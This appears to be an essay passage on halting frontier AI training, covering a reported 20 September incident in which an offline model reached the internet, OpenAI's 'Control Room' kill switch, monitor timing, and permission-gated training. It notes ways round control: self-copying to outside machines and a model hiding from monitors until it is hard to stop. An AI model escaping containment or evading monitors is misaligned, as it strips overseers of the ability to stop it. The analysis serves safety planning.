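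On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline reached a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and resumed them on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot reports that the company decided not to continue training that model and planned to start again from scratch.

So a leading company can stop, even when stopping does it considerable harm. But OpenAI decided by itself when to stop, what the pause covered and when it was safe to resume. People outside the company had no vote and no right to be told beforehand. The pauses also came after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the first serious incident were a takeoff.

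In November the company described a faster way to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that keeps track of the models running in its research and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and flags a job that looks dangerous.
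2. The monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks a server for more output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

Servers briefly store earlier permissions, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is trying to remove. If Control Room breaks down or is tampered with, the servers refuse every request until it works again, so an AI can't keep itself running just by disabling the switch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training now takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

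This works only on computers that check with Control Room. A model that had copied itself to rented machines elsewhere could keep running, and so could any other company's model.

### How long it takes to notice

The 35 seconds begin once a person or monitoring program has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If both steps took the full time, the process would last an hour and 35 seconds. An instant switch would shorten that by only about 1%, because the rest of the time is for noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

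On 20 September the alert came within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Because the problem had been noticed quickly, a working halt system would have ended the run much sooner. In the Hugging Face case the delay was in detection, since OpenAI took nine days after the breach to connect it with its own agents.

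To compare these times with a takeoff, suppose that an AI becomes a thousand times as capable over the whole takeoff, doubling at a steady rate. The table gives its ability at the moment it stops, relative to its ability when the trouble began:

| Length of takeoff | OpenAI's August targets plus Control Room (1 hour) | 20 September (2 h 48 min) | Hugging Face (9 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.2 times | 25 times | Takeoff already over |
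| 3 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | Takeoff already over |
| 6 months | No real change | No real change | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | No real change | No real change | 1.03 times |

If everything went as planned, a switch that took an hour would be fast enough for a three-day takeoff, and perhaps even for a six-hour one. Most of the literature on hard takeoffs suggests a worse result, though Bostrom made an exception for responses that people had prepared in advance. But with a nine-day delay, the speed of the switch matters only if the takeoff lasts for months.

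The planned hour is also optimistic, because the first 30 minutes begin only when a monitor detects the activity, which may be long after it started. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model improving its own training code at its developers' request might do none of these things, and the first signs of a takeoff could look like unusually fast research progress. To catch that, a company would need an alarm for the pace of improvement, like the counter in Yudkowsky's plan for controlled ascent. A model that understood how the monitors worked might also manage to look harmless until it had become difficult to stop.

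Letting the monitors halt a job without waiting for staff would save up to half an hour, but an AI would then make the decision. OpenAI already expects models to do most of its security work soon. People would still have chosen the rules in advance, as a patient chooses her surgeon before being anaesthetised, but they would not monitor the jobs themselves.

A company can make each round of training wait for permission, so that stopping doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI treats that as a distant goal because each new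 level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

Under such a permission system, the AI waits until somebody agrees, whereas a halt system lets it run until somebody objects. If every review took a week and each round of training doubled the AI's ability, a thousandfold rise would take ten rounds and so at least ten weeks, however fast the machines were. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, the reviewers would have to approve something they only partly understood, but they could judge it one doubling at a time and refuse at any point. The reviews would not stop a huge leap within a single round, and a rival that skipped them could finish all ten rounds during the first review.
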